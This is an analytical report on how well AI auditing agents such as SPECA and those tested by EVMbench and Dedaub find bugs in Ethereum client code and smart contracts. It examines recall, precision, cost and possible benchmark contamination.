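| Invariant | At all times | A computer stores at least the required number of data columns |
| Precondition | Before an operation | The number of inputs equals the number of commitments before a check begins |
| Postcondition | After an operation | A newly assigned set of data covers all the required parts of the network |
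| Trust assumption | Taken for granted, not enforced by this program | The execution client supplies valid block data |

Step 5 resembles the informal correctness proofs in Anthropic's experiment. SPECA treats the specification as correct, so it attributes any mismatch it finds to an error in the code.

### The KZG batch check

The main example in the April paper comes from c-kzg-4844, a cryptographic library that several clients use. Fusaka, an Ethereum upgrade that went live on 3 December 2025, introduced a way to confirm that a large piece of data is available on the network. Wagner and Zapico explain in *A Documentation of Ethereum's PeerDAS* that a computer can do this by downloading random samples instead of all of it. Each sample comes with a proof that it belongs to the data, and the computer checks this proof against a short cryptographic fingerprint called a KZG commitment. According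 to zkSecurity's *Audit of PeerDAS KZG libraries*, a computer can check samples from several pieces of data in a single batch.

A batch check is a little like grading a set of arithmetic answers by adding up their errors. If one answer is 3 too high and another is 3 too low, the errors cancel and both wrong answers pass. Multiplying each error by an unpredictable number before adding makes this very unlikely. The library derives this number, called the challenge, from the contents of the batch. The protection is weaker if the challenge doesn't depend on everything in the batch.

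Suppose a batch has two samples from data A and one from data B, so its list of commitments is A, A, B. The specification requires the challenge to use the list without duplicates, which is A, B. The library built this shorter list, but as the security company Aikido (2025) explains in an advisory, it used only the list's length. It took the first two entries of the original list, A and A, so B had no effect on the challenge.

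SPECA had a property stating that the challenge must use the list without duplicates. The model found the function that computes the challenge and tried to show that it receives this list, but the function receives the original list. The model concluded that this difference could let invalid proofs pass. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, which Aikido rates low risk and considers hard to exploit.

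Ordinary tests would probably miss this flaw, because a batch of valid proofs passes regardless of the challenge. For the same reason, this library and a correct one would agree on all honestly generated data, so differential testing would need an unusual input to tell them apart.

### The 2025 contest

The Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka $2,000,000 Audit Contest!* (2025) invited researchers to find vulnerabilities in the Fusaka upgrade before it reached the network. The contest ran on Sherlock's platform from 15 September to 13 October 2025, after extensive internal review of the code.

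The rules based severity on how much of the network a flaw could affect. For example, a flaw was High if an attacker could use it to crash more than 33% of the network with a single message, and Low if the share was more than 0.01%. A bug that crashed Lighthouse could therefore be High, while the same bug in Grandine would barely qualify as Low. Suggestions with no direct security risk were Informational, and were valid only if the client's team changed the code in response.

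Kamba and Sannai entered an early version of SPECA in the contest and submitted 54 reports. Before submission, people spent about ten minutes checking each generated report and another 30 on the demonstration and write-up of each one that passed. The judges accepted 17 reports, one as Low and 16 as Informational. By Kamba and Sannai's count, SPECA found none of the contest's five High and two Medium issues, and one of its eight Low issues.

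SPECA's acceptance rate was 31%, slightly better than the 27% for everyone else's submissions. Because of the contest format, the results may understate what SPECA could find. The teams published fixes as soon as someone reported a valid flaw, after which that flaw was no longer eligible. Eight of the 37 rejected reports described problems already known or reported.

Of the 37 rejections, 21 resulted from SPECA's wrong assumptions about whom the system trusts or what the contest covered. Its prompts treated messages from the execution client as untrusted, so it reported ways a malicious execution client could harm the consensus client on the same computer. The contest rules treated the execution client as trusted, so these reports could be right about the code and still not describe a vulnerability. Only five rejections were due to incorrect code analysis, and the other three reports were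 out of scope.

A program should trust some parties and not others, but a protocol specification may leave out which ones because its writers take this for granted. Kamba and Sannai therefore had SPECA write down which components it trusts before it starts checking. This step became part of the filter in the current version.

Kamba and Sannai then ran the revised SPECA on the six consensus clients and compared its findings with the 11 High, Medium and Low issues from the contest. They counted a finding as a match only if it described the same kind of bug in the same code with the same cause. SPECA found three of the 11, including two of the three High issues. They say this would have put it ahead of 49 of 51 contestants. But the contestants were looking for unpublished flaws under a deadline, whereas the researchers had already studied why their first version failed. The comparison also covers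 only 51 contestants, while Sherlock counted more than 510 participants.

### Errors found in several clients

Of the 17 valid reports from the live contest, 13 came from finding a flaw in one client and then looking for the same flaw in others. In one case, a client failed to apply an upper limit, and checking the others for that mistake produced three more findings. Of the other four reports, three came from checking code directly against the specification and one came from a generated test.

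This is good evidence that different teams make similar mistakes. It is weaker evidence for the semantic blind spot, which requires every client to be wrong in the same way. If some clients are right, differential testing can still reveal the error. For example, one property in the April paper requires clients to take certain data limits from the official schedule when an upgrade begins. Nimbus did this, while Grandine, Lighthouse and Prysm used a default value from their own settings. Comparing Nimbus with any of the other three at the right moment would have exposed the difference.

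Neither paper identifies an error that all the clients made. Even so, checking other clients for a known flaw has practical advantages over waiting for two clients to disagree. It doesn't require an input that triggers the flaw, and developers can tell from the specification which client needs to change.

Kamba and Sannai suggest that AI coding assistants may be making shared errors more common, because teams using similar models could receive similar bad code. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not examine whether a model wrote any of the faulty code.

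### The April re-experiment

For the April paper, Kamba and colleagues ran the current version of SPECA on seven clients and three supporting libraries from the contest. A Claude Opus model wrote the properties and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the code. SPECA found eight of the 15 High, Medium and Low issues using only the properties it generated, and all 15 after people added seven more properties.

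| Test of SPECA | Issues found | Were the contest results known? |
|---|---|---|
| Live contest, 2025 | 1 of 15 | No |
| Re-run reported in February 2026 | 3 of 11 | Yes |
| April 2026, automatic properties only | 8 of 15 | Yes |
| April 2026, with seven handwritten properties | 15 of 15 | Yes |

These scores measure recall only against what the contest found, and the contest didn't find everything. The Ethereum Foundation's retrospective also lists a bug in Prysm that affected the live network around the time of the upgrade.

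Kamba and colleagues also report four bugs outside the 15, all of which the developers had fixed. These were the KZG flaw, an inverted condition in Lodestar, a missing array check in Nimbus, and an incorrect calculation in Prysm of which part of the network should carry certain data. The fixes are good evidence that the code was wrong, but they don't show that SPECA found the bugs first, since it ran after the contest and the paper identifies the fixes as independent.

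### Were the handwritten properties based on the answers?

The April paper doesn't say whether the people who wrote the seven properties by hand used the contest results. Kamba and Sannai knew those results, because the February paper lists the eight issues that the earlier re-run had missed. The subjects of the handwritten properties closely match several of those issues.

| Subject of the handwritten properties | Issue missed in the earlier re-run |
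|---|---|
| Whether a cache key includes everything it should | Prysm wrongly reuses the stored result of a proof check |
| Refreshing information when an upgrade begins | Nimbus keeps outdated information after the upgrade |
| Limits on how much data a computer undertakes to store | A remote attacker can disable Nimbus by claiming a very large amount |
| The "identity element" of an elliptic curve | Lighthouse mishandles the "point at infinity", another name for the same thing |

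The authors therefore very likely wrote at least some of these properties to catch flaws they already knew about. If so, the test that produced the score of 15 was less like a real audit than like the informed setting in Anthropic's experiment, where the researchers supplied the rule that the program broke.

The result is still useful because it shows that Sonnet 4.5 could recognise these violations in large programs in several languages once it knew what to check. Unlike Anthropic's model, SPECA also had to work through many properties that the code satisfied. Of 647 results from the checking step, 545 reported either no vulnerability or a problem outside the scope.

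The score of eight is a better guide to what SPECA can do without help, but the contest results may have influenced that too. The standard instructions for step 5 tell the model to confirm that cache and deduplication keys use complete inputs. This is a sensible general rule, but it also fits the Prysm caching issue and the KZG flaw very closely. The researchers also removed two parts of the filter after seeing that they discarded real findings, so the filter's perfect record of keeping High, Medium and Low issues partly results from tuning it on the same data.

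Contamination is less of a concern for the checking step, because Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 while the contest was still running. The paper doesn't specify which version of Opus wrote the properties, so that model could have been newer.

A cleaner test would be to publish the full list of properties before a contest begins and score it afterwards. The live contest is the only one of the four tests whose answers nobody could have known. But it used an early version of SPECA, so its score of one in 15 probably understates what the current version would find.

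### Did the contest miss the KZG flaw?

Kamba and colleagues present the KZG flaw as SPECA's most striking discovery and say it was "missed by 366 human auditors". That figure is a mistake, because 366 is the number of submissions to the contest, not people, according to the February paper.

The claim that they all missed the flaw is almost certainly wrong as well. The February paper lists contest issue 203, a High finding titled "Weak Fiat-Shamir in c-kzg-4844 verify_cell_kzg_proof_batch". Fiat-Shamir is the method that derives the challenge from the contents of the batch. Aikido's advisory, published on 8 October 2025 while the contest was still running, also calls the duplicate-list flaw "Weak Fiat-Shamir". The April paper even includes issue 203 among the 15 contest issues that SPECA recovered.

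Neither paper describes a second weakness of the same kind in the same function, though the contest could have found one. If a contestant found the same flaw, the live version of SPECA missed it, since Kamba and Sannai attribute one of their seven High and Medium misses to a flaw in this library. The April paper's count of additional bugs would then be three, not four.

Judges would probably have accepted the Nimbus error, one of the other three, only if it could be reached through an interface for outside requests. The other route is the channel between a computer's two clients, which the contest treated as trusted.

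### How much the specification contributed

SPECA's developers argue that it finds bugs that a reviewer could not find from the code alone. To test this, they retrospectively classified each of the 15 properties that had caught the contest issues as dependent on the specification or inferable from the code, and judged all 15 to depend on the specification. This conflicts with the paper's introduction, which describes the contest's 15 vulnerabilities as "all recognizable as local code defects".

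Finding issue 40 clearly depends on the specification. Fusaka requires a client to look up the next block's proposer in a list prepared in advance, instead of calculating it. The faulty code correctly followed the old method and calculated the proposer, so a reviewer could not tell from the code alone that the rule had changed.

An experienced security reviewer would suspect some other issues without reading Ethereum's specification, although the specification would confirm what the code should do. For example, Lodestar accepted data with invalid signatures and passed it on, and an attacker could disable Nimbus by sending a very large number. The contestants presumably found some issues without starting from the specification, but nobody has recorded how they found each one.

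The classification would be more convincing if people who had not built SPECA had made it. A direct test would be to give the same model the same code and checking steps without the specification, and count how many of the 15 it finds.

Kamba and colleagues compared SPECA with RepoAudit, a tool that starts from the code, on 15 projects written in C and C++. When both used the model DeepSeek R1, RepoAudit had a precision of 87% and cost about $9, while SPECA had a precision of 73% and cost about $94. With Sonnet 4.5, SPECA's precision rose to 89%, equal to RepoAudit's best with any model. It also reported 12 possible bugs that RepoAudit had not. But the test covered memory leaks and other memory errors, which are nearly always bugs whatever the program is for, so it has little bearing on detecting mismatches with a specification.

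### Precision, false alarms and cost

In the April re-experiment, SPECA produced 102 findings before the filter and 72 after it. The filter removed 20 false alarms and ten real but minor findings. How precise the remaining 72 were depends on what counts as real:

- **Strict precision, 26.4%.** Nineteen findings matched one of the 15 rated contest issues.
- **Confirmed as useful, 59.7%.** Another 24 were real but minor, or described something that the developers had at least partly fixed.
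- **Broad precision, 66.7%.** Five more were plausible but unconfirmed.

The strict figure understates precision because it counts the additional fixed bugs as failures, while the broad figure overstates it by counting unconfirmed findings as correct. The middle figure is the most useful for a team deciding whether to read SPECA's reports, though it depends on the researchers' own judgement of which minor findings were real.

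Duplicate findings can't explain the gap between the strict and broad figures, although Kamba and colleagues attribute part of it to several properties catching the same issue. Every finding that matches a rated issue counts as a success, including duplicates. Grouping related findings does give a reader fewer things to examine, since it reduces the 72 findings to 39 separate problems, 19 of which match a rated issue.

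The choice of clients may also have raised the precision. The re-experiment left out four of the contest's 11 clients, including Go Ethereum, the most widely used execution client. If those four had no rated issues, testing them could have added false alarms but no strict matches.

There were 44 distinct false alarms across the results before and after filtering. According to the abstract, all of them had one of three causes, but the researchers traced only 16. Eight came from wrong assumptions about trust, as in the live contest, six from misreading the code, and two from misreading the specification. The filter caught four of the eight trust errors and four of the six code errors, but neither misreading of the specification. In those two cases the text was ambiguous, and the protocol's developers understood it differently. The filter could not detect this because it checks only whether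 the code can run, where an attack comes from and what the review covers.

In preliminary work on SPECA, the model was simply told to find bugs, and 88% of its reports were false alarms. It was later told to argue that a property holds, which gives it a definite claim to examine before it reports anything. In the April re-experiment, 43% of its findings were false alarms before filtering. This difference is consistent with the overcorrection seen on short programs. But the paper barely describes the preliminary work, and other parts of SPECA also changed, so the new instruction may not account for the whole improvement.

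The model fees for the April re-experiment were $400 to $620, or roughly $27 to $41 for each of the 15 issues. Checking all ten targets took about 42 minutes with many agents running in parallel. These figures exclude human labor. An initial review of 72 findings would take 12 hours at the ten minutes per report that Kamba and Sannai measured in the live contest. At the April paper's rate of $200 to $500 an hour for manual auditing, that review would cost $2,400 to $6,000, several times as much as the model. Writing the seven extra properties also took expert time, which the paper doesn't count.

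The Ethereum Foundation (2026) had a similar experience with its own AI agents. The agents found real bugs, including one that let an outsider crash part of the networking software that consensus clients use. Finding bugs took surprisingly little work compared with separating the real ones from those that only looked real. According to AI News' *Nyx Foundation's AI Bug Detection System "SPECA" Selected for Ethereum Foundation Research* (2026), the Foundation also awarded a grant to bring SPECA into its security work over four months.

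### The properties limit what SPECA can find

Kamba and colleagues conclude that SPECA's coverage now depends mainly on the quality of the properties it extracts, and less on how well the model reasons about code. The strongest evidence is that SPECA went from finding eight issues to finding 15 when only the properties changed, though the team probably aimed some of the new properties at flaws it already knew about.

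The missing properties mostly concerned unusual cases in the cryptography and rules about how a client's information should change over time. Writing them required mathematical knowledge or combining several documents. SPECA looks for requirements in sentences with words such as MUST and SHOULD, so it can easily miss a rule that no single sentence states.

The paper also compares models on the C and C++ projects. Claude Sonnet 4 reported 18 possible new bugs and 13 false alarms, while the stronger Sonnet 4.5 reported 12 and six. Kamba and colleagues suggest that the stronger model kept more closely to the stated properties, while the weaker one also examined nearby code and sometimes found a real bug there. DeepSeek R1 doesn't fit this pattern, since it reported only seven possible new bugs but had 15 false alarms, the most of the three. Few of the possible bugs have outside confirmation.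 The researchers submitted eight proposed fixes to the projects. Two received some confirmation, and maintainers rejected two others as false alarms.

If the explanation is right, a better model will make fewer mistakes on the properties it receives but won't make up for missing ones. Filling the gaps by hand may be practical for Ethereum, because every client has to follow the same specification. SPECA could use the seven handwritten properties on all ten targets, so they had to be written only once.

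## Findings from audit contests and later exploits

SPECA starts with a specification and checks the code against it. Most tests of AI auditors instead give an agent a project's code and ask it to find ways that users could lose money, whether or not those contradict anything the project wrote about how the code should behave. The best known of these tests, EVMbench, uses flaws from past audits. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 66% of them. But many of the flaws are familiar coding errors that a reviewer can recognise without knowing what the project intended, so this score does not measure how often the agent catches mismatches.

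### How EVMbench works

OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench in February 2026 with 120 flaws from 40 code repositories. Most come from Code4rena contests, and according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), some come from the security review of Tempo, a payments blockchain. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) explains that the benchmark includes only High-severity flaws that could cost someone money. It therefore excludes mismatches between a contract and its documentation that don't put money at risk.

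In the detection task, an agent in a container without internet access reads the repository and writes an audit report. For each known flaw, another model, GPT-5, compares the whole report with a description of the flaw and decides whether the report covers it. The report has to identify the same underlying error in the same part of the code, and a single repair has to fix both the reported flaw and the known one. If the known flaw in `late_fee` were the missing 5-euro maximum, a report that the function overcharges 65-year-olds would not count. The score is the share of known flaws that GPT-5 finds in the agent's reports. The best score in the original evaluation was 45.6%, which The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* attributes to Claude Opus 4.6.

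OpenAI's announcement does not list the documentation in each repository. The best evidence of what agents read comes from Gao and colleagues, who recorded each step of their own runs. The agents typically read the instructions, explored the directories and looked at the README for the code under review before analysing the code. A README may contain a project's most important rules or only installation instructions. Gao and colleagues did not run the agents without these files, so their results don't measure how much the documentation helped.

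### The March 2026 re-evaluation

The original evaluation tested 14 combinations of model, scaffold and settings. It nearly always ran each model in its maker's own scaffold, which made it hard to tell whether a good score came from the model or from the software around it. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested 26 combinations on the same flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 again found the most, with 57 of the 120 (47.5%). Gemini 3.1 Pro with some added tools was second with 45, and the 16 GPT combinations each found between 26 and 35.

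Below first place, small changes moved a model several positions in the ranking. GPT-5.3-Codex found 33 flaws when set to reason briefly and 27 when set to reason at length, while GPT-5.2 did better with more reasoning. Replacing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the score from 20 to 42. OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, found two to six more flaws than Anthropic's or OpenAI's own scaffold in five of six same-model comparisons.

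Peng and colleagues conclude that the scaffold materially affects the results. But they ran most combinations only once, and some runs timed out before the agent submitted a report. Gao and colleagues later ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in the same three scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold made almost no difference to the number of flaws it found (32, 34 and 34).

### Incidents that the models could not have seen

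About 36 of EVMbench's 40 repositories date from before August 2025, and the contest reports are public. OpenZeppelin (2026) points out that the training cut-offs are May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, so both were probably trained on many of the answers. Blocking internet access during the test doesn't remove answers that a model has already learned. Peng and colleagues share this concern, but they have no direct evidence that any model was recalling a report.

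They therefore collected 22 real incidents from after mid-February 2026, too late for any of the tested models to have trained on them. In each, an attacker exploited a single serious logic flaw and caused a confirmed loss. Eight of the combinations searched the affected contracts.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 65%, finding 13 of its 20 graded incidents. Timeouts and grading failures removed the other two. GPT-5.3-Codex also found 13 but was graded on all 22, so it scored 59%. There is too little evidence to say which did better.

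The 65% also doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 did better on new code than on old contests. An EVMbench repository has three known flaws on average, and OpenAI notes that agents sometimes stop after finding one, whereas each incident had only one flaw to find. Comparing the two scores therefore can't show how much contamination inflated the contest results.

Peng and colleagues also use the incidents to argue that model rankings are unstable. Gemini 3.1 Pro with added tools did fall from second place to last. They also cite GLM-5's rise from 25th to seventh, but only eight combinations took the second test, and GLM-5 ranked seventh among those eight on both tests. One version of GPT-5.3-Codex moved up sharply. The other six combinations, including GLM-5, finished in the same order on both tests.

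In March 2026, agents failed in all 110 exploitation attempts on these incidents. But three months later, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported a best exploitation score of 44% on a set of mostly older incidents.

### Which flaws depend on the project's intent

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the re-evaluation breaks down the detection scores by type of flaw. Huang and colleagues do classify the 541 real exploits in their own benchmark:

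| Cause | Share of exploits |
|---|---|
| Accounting error | 32% |
| Price manipulation | 23% |
| Missing or faulty access control | 18% |
| Poor checking of inputs | 17% |
| Reentrancy | 9% |

Reentrancy is the problem in the earlier bank example, where another contract's code runs before a withdrawal has finished. These categories don't separate mismatches from other flaws either. An accounting error could break a fee rule specific to one project, or it could be a mistake that would be wrong in any contract.

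All 26 combinations succeeded on the repository of a project called Canto, and the average score on two others was 88%. Peng and colleagues say that these easy tasks involve well-known patterns such as missing access controls and simple reentrancy. Huang and colleagues give a similar example from a real theft. The SafeMoon token's function for destroying tokens didn't check who was calling it, so anyone could destroy someone else's tokens. A reviewer doesn't need SafeMoon's documentation to know that this is wrong, because no project would want it. EVMbench's instructions already include the only rule needed, that people should not lose their money.

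Audit contests turned up many simple errors, as EVMbench's easy tasks show. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) argues that contest prizes encourage reviewers to pass over bugs a machine could detect and look for complex flaws in a project's business logic, so one might expect contest findings to depend more on intent than they do.

Four repositories had average scores between 0% and 4%. According to Peng and colleagues, their flaws involve subtle rounding, inconsistencies that develop over several steps, or project-specific logic. Peng and colleagues describe in detail three hard detection tasks, one exploitation task, and one of the recent incidents. They don't classify the cases by intent, but their descriptions imply what a reviewer had to know.

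| Case | Found by | What a reviewer had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase Smart Wallet | 1 of 26 | An order to remove an owner should remove the same owner on every blockchain |
| Abracadabra | 4 of 26 found at least one of four flaws | How the project should value assets and which way it should round |
| Sequence | 0 of 26 | What a signature should authorise when it is combined with others |
| Curves | Exploitation task only | Who may change the settings and how the fees should be divided |
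| Incident involving an exchange | 1 of 8 | Only the expected exchange pool should be able to trigger a payment |

The Coinbase case is the clearest example of a mismatch with intent. A wallet can have several owners and exist on several blockchains, and its code allowed an order signed for one blockchain to be reused on another. One such order removes an owner by their position in a list. If the list differs between blockchains, "remove owner 2" might remove Alice on one and Bob on the other. The code follows the order correctly both times, and removing Bob is wrong only because the signer meant Alice. Only Claude Opus 4.6 found this flaw. It recommended identifying the owner directly, which is how the developers eventually fixed it.

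All 26 combinations missed one of the Abracadabra flaws, in which the code rounded a number in the wrong direction. Rounding up and rounding down are both valid arithmetic, so the right choice depends on who is supposed to bear the difference.

One of the two flaws in Sequence let a chain of signatures bypass a component called the checkpointer. Opus 4.6 examined how the checkpointer handles chained signatures and wrongly declared it secure, so a pointer to that part of the code would not have been enough. This differs from Anthropic's blind setting, where the main difficulty was probably that the model didn't know what to check.

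The incident involving an exchange depends least on the project's own intent. The exchange calls a function in the project's contract to collect payment during a trade, and the contract didn't check that the caller was the exchange. The need for this check comes from how the exchange works and applies to any contract connected to it in this way.

The 22 incidents show a similar range. Six of the flaws were clear errors within one function, and all or nearly all of the eight combinations found each of them. No combination found four others, and only one found each of another five. These harder flaws usually involved several contracts or assumptions about which outside parties to trust. SPECA also had trouble with assumptions about trust, but in its case they led to false alarms.

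Flaws that depend on intent therefore seem harder to find, though the evidence is weak. Peng and colleagues chose the cases, and the hard ones also require following more code through more steps. Nobody tested whether the agents would succeed if given the missing rule. In EVMbench's repair task, GPT-5.2 repaired 90% of the flaws when told which mechanism was broken, while the newer GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 41.5% without that hint. But a model can learn from such a hint where to look as well as what is wrong, as it can from the invariants in Anthropic's informed setting.

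### Scores from later in 2026

The models in these case studies are now old. The independent scores that Gao and colleagues published in September 2026 cover models released in April and May, and newer models may do better. Gao and colleagues tested each model with and without 83 "skills", which are folders of written instructions that an agent can choose to open. These skills contained checklists, warning signs and procedures for auditing smart contracts.

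| Model | Flaws found without skills | Flaws found with skills available | Audits in which it opened a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79 of 120 (66%) | 97 of 120 (81%) | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 (52%) | 64 (53%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47 (39%) | 50 (42%) | 13 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36 (30%) | 41 (34%) | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, in three scaffolds | 32 to 34 (27–28%) | 29 to 32 (24–27%) | 0 or 1 |

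Only GPT-5.5 used the skills consistently, and it made similar gains when Gao and colleagues repeated the test twice. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened a skill, so the two extra flaws it found are probably due to chance.

GPT-5.5 found 18 more flaws with the skills, which mostly gave general advice on smart contracts, most often about reentrancy, loss of precision in arithmetic, and access control. If that advice was enough to produce the improvement, a good part of EVMbench probably tests knowledge of common errors rather than an understanding of what each project's code is meant to do. However, 12 of the skills included case studies or past incidents, so the improvement may instead have come from skills that contained some of the benchmark's answers.

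Without skills, GPT-5.5 found 79, 79 and 78 flaws in three runs. Those flaws accounted for 50%, 64% and 56% of the original prize money, so each run found a different set. Combining the reports from several runs would find more flaws, but there would be more reports to check.

GPT-5.5 also had the best detection score in CyberChainBench, but there it was only 37.5%. The agents in that test start with the address of a contract already in use and receive no project documents. About a fifth of the contracts have no published source code. The agents also have to name the faulty function and the type of flaw. The lower score therefore reflects a different and probably harder task.

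Vendors report higher figures. In April 2026 Nethermind claimed 67% for its tool AuditAgent, compared with 47% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 38% for GPT-5.2. Peng and colleagues measured at most 28% for GPT-5.2, so even the baseline depends heavily on who runs the test. Three of the 40 repositories were also in Nethermind's internal benchmark, which may have helped the company tune its tool to them. In June 2026 a vendor claimed 91.45%, which is not comparable with the independent scores.

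### False alarms and the answer key

EVMbench does not penalize agents for extra reports, so Gao and colleagues also measured the share of reports that matched a known flaw. Without skills, that share was 29% for GPT-5.5, 20% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 9% in the worst case. GPT-5.5's 79 matching reports came with 195 that did not match, or about five per project. Checking those 195 would take more than 32 hours at the ten minutes per report measured in SPECA.

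Some of the 195 may be real, since the answer key contains only serious flaws that human auditors found. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no reliable way to tell a new discovery from a false alarm. The same problem affects a test on eight audits by the firm Dedaub, which Mansouri describes in *AI Smart Contract Audit*. The next section covers that test.

The judge appears to cause fewer errors. Peng and colleagues tested it on altered versions of the correct answers. GPT-5 accepted all 120 that still described the right flaw. It also accepted three of 120 that no longer did, and four of 120 wrong answers that began with a false claim that they matched the correct one. Two newer models made only one mistake of each kind. These results may be too favourable, because GPT-5 itself wrote the altered versions, and an agent's real report can be vaguer and only partly correct, which makes it harder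 to judge.

The answer key also has mistakes. OpenZeppelin reviewed entries from after August 2025, which the models were least likely to have seen in training, and judged four of them invalid, all from Tempo. One describes a supposed flaw in which a subtraction goes below zero and wraps around to a huge number, letting someone drain deposits. In the contract's version of Solidity, such a subtraction cancels the whole transaction. An agent that correctly treats this code as safe loses a point, just as models did for rejecting faulty reference solutions in the Python benchmarks. OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest because it sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, but anyone can check its objections against the code. A later version of OpenAI's announcement lists 117 flaws instead of 120 and doesn't explain the change.

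## Eight professional audits repeated by AI agents

EVMbench includes only high-severity flaws, so its scores don't show how well agents find less severe ones. Dedaub, a firm that audits smart contracts, tested agents on a wider range of severities. It had agents review the code from eight of its past audits without seeing the reports, then compared the findings. The reports listed 61 serious bugs, and the agents together found 32 of them. They found most of the critical and high-severity bugs but only 38% of the medium ones. Mansouri presented the results at a conference in Mumbai, and Dedaub published them on 27 November 2026.

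### How the test worked

Six of the projects used Solidity, one used Move (a language of the Sui blockchain), and one ran on the TON blockchain. They ranged from a few hundred lines of code to more than 12,000. Two to four auditors had spent 4 to 30 working days on each. Of the 61 serious bugs they reported, eight were critical, 14 high and 39 medium.

The simplest setup gave a leading model one short prompt to audit the code. Others added checklists, or ran public security scanners and had a model sort through the warnings. The most elaborate setups were Dedaub's own pipelines, which map the project, search for flaws in parallel, and try to prove each one before reporting it.

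An AI matcher checked whether each finding described a bug that was also in the human report. Dedaub also manually reviewed each agent's ten most severe findings per project, excluding any rated below medium.

Mansouri's description of the method doesn't say whether the agents received any project documents. If they had only the code, the test resembles Anthropic's blind setting. Human auditors start by learning what a project is for. Dedaub's *How Smart Contracts Are Audited* describes two phases, in which auditors first work out how the code should behave in legitimate use and then try to break it.

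### Results by severity

Dedaub ran the test in June 2026 and again about four months later with newer models. On the six Solidity projects, which had 22 of the serious bugs, the median setup found ten (45%) in the second run, up from five (23%) in June. All the setups together found 16 (73%), up from 13 (59%).

The combined score counts a bug if any setup found it, so a customer who ran only one setup should expect a score closer to the median.

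The table gives the combined results for all eight projects.

| Severity | Bugs in the human reports | Found by at least one agent | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| High | 14 | 11 | 79% |
| Medium | 39 | 15 | 38% |
| Total | 61 | 32 | 52% |

The difference between critical and high bugs means nothing, since finding one more critical bug would have raised the critical score to 88%. The drop for medium bugs is much larger, but a single project may account for a good part of it. The Move project had 28 of the 61 serious bugs, and the agents found only nine of those 28, so 19 of the 29 missed bugs were there. Only five of the missed bugs were critical or high, so at least 14 of the 24 missed medium bugs came from the Move project.

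Move is much less common than Solidity, so the agents may have missed some of these bugs because they were less proficient in it. In June, they had found only three of the 28, and Mansouri suggests that newer models have had more training on such languages. On the other seven projects, the agents together found 23 of 33 serious bugs, or 70%.

Each agent also ran only once, so the test doesn't measure how much an agent's results vary between runs. On the Solidity projects, one bug changes a score by 4.5 percentage points, so small differences between setups could be luck.

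### Why agents might miss medium bugs

According to Mansouri, the medium-severity bugs that agents still miss tend to involve business logic, accounting and the protocol's own specification. This fits the EVMbench evidence, where project-specific logic was among the hardest material. But the article gives no counts by type, so readers can't tell how strong the tendency is or whether the medium-severity bugs that agents did find were of the same types.

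Dedaub's severity definitions suggest one reason for the pattern. Dedaub's audit report *Ebisu ~ CCIP Integration* (2025) defines a bug as critical if any knowledgeable outsider could profitably use it to drain funds, or if a malfunction could cause severe losses. Its examples of medium bugs include a programming error that makes part of the contract unusable and a loss that happens only when an outside system misbehaves. An agent can recognise a way to drain funds without a specification, but it often can't tell that a feature works incorrectly without knowing what the feature is supposed to do.

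Human auditors have the same difficulty. The Ebisu report says that the audit mainly targeted security, and that auditors can typically check whether ordinary use works correctly only if the client provides a complete and unambiguous specification. Without one, they often trusted the code's calculations. If the eight older audits followed the same practice, their reports probably omit some mismatches too, and an agent that found one would get no credit for it in the recall scores.

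Dedaub's *Stable Jack* (2024), which may be one of the eight audits, describes several kinds of medium-severity bugs in an investment project. The developers had decided that users should no longer hold a certain token directly. The tokens were supposed to stay in a pool, and users would own shares of it. One bug was that any user could take the tokens out with the pool's withdrawal function. Most pools allow withdrawals, so the function looks wrong only to someone who knows about the decision.

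Another of the project's medium-severity bugs was an accounting error that a reviewer could spot from the code alone. When the contract collected fees, it created new units of one token, then transferred an amount calculated for a different token. Suppose the fees were 10 tokens worth $20 each. The contract would create 200 tokens worth $1 each, then send the pool only 10 of them. The two amounts have different names in the code and are used in adjacent statements. The label "accounting" therefore includes errors that have little to do with a project's particular intentions.

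Severity is also an imperfect measure of how hard a bug is to find. The Stable Jack developers were still writing the code during the audit, and Dedaub sometimes gave a medium rating to simple calculation mistakes that it would have rated high in a finished product.

Checklists may not help much with project-specific bugs, because a general checklist can't include a rule that only one project has. Gao and colleagues found that the auditing skills they collected cover the classic smart contract risks well but those specific to particular protocols unevenly. Repeating Dedaub's test with a full specification for each project would show how many of the missed medium-severity bugs the agents could find.

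### Plain models and purpose-built pipelines

In the second run, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each found more with a single prompt than the full pipelines had found in June. Mansouri attributes most of this gain to the models and concludes that the gap between plain models and purpose-built agents is narrowing.

| Share of serious Solidity bugs found | June 2026 | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 23% | 45% |
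| Best purpose-built agent | 40% | 60% |

Whether the gap between the best purpose-built agent and the plain model is closing depends on the measure. The agent found 1.7 times as many bugs as the plain model in June and 1.3 times as many in the second run. But its lead shrank only from 17 percentage points to 15, a change smaller than one bug in 22. Measured by missed bugs, its advantage grew slightly, from 22% fewer misses than the plain model in June to 27% fewer in the second run.

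The second comparison may also be uneven. Dedaub's heaviest pipeline had the highest score, but the firm had re-run it on only four of the six Solidity projects. If those four were easier than the other two, 60% is too high.

That pipeline cost about $756 in model time per 10,000 lines of code, 34 to 58 times the $13 to $22 for a single prompt. That is still cheap compared with human work. Two auditors working four eight-hour days put in 64 hours, which costs $12,800 to $32,000 at the $200 to $500 an hour that SPECA's developers assume for manual auditing. For a contract that will hold a lot of money, finding even one more serious bug would justify the more expensive setup. The model costs don't include the time people spend checking the findings.

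A pipeline directs the model's search in several stages. Newer models increasingly plan the search themselves, but Mansouri thinks an experienced auditor is still better at directing it.
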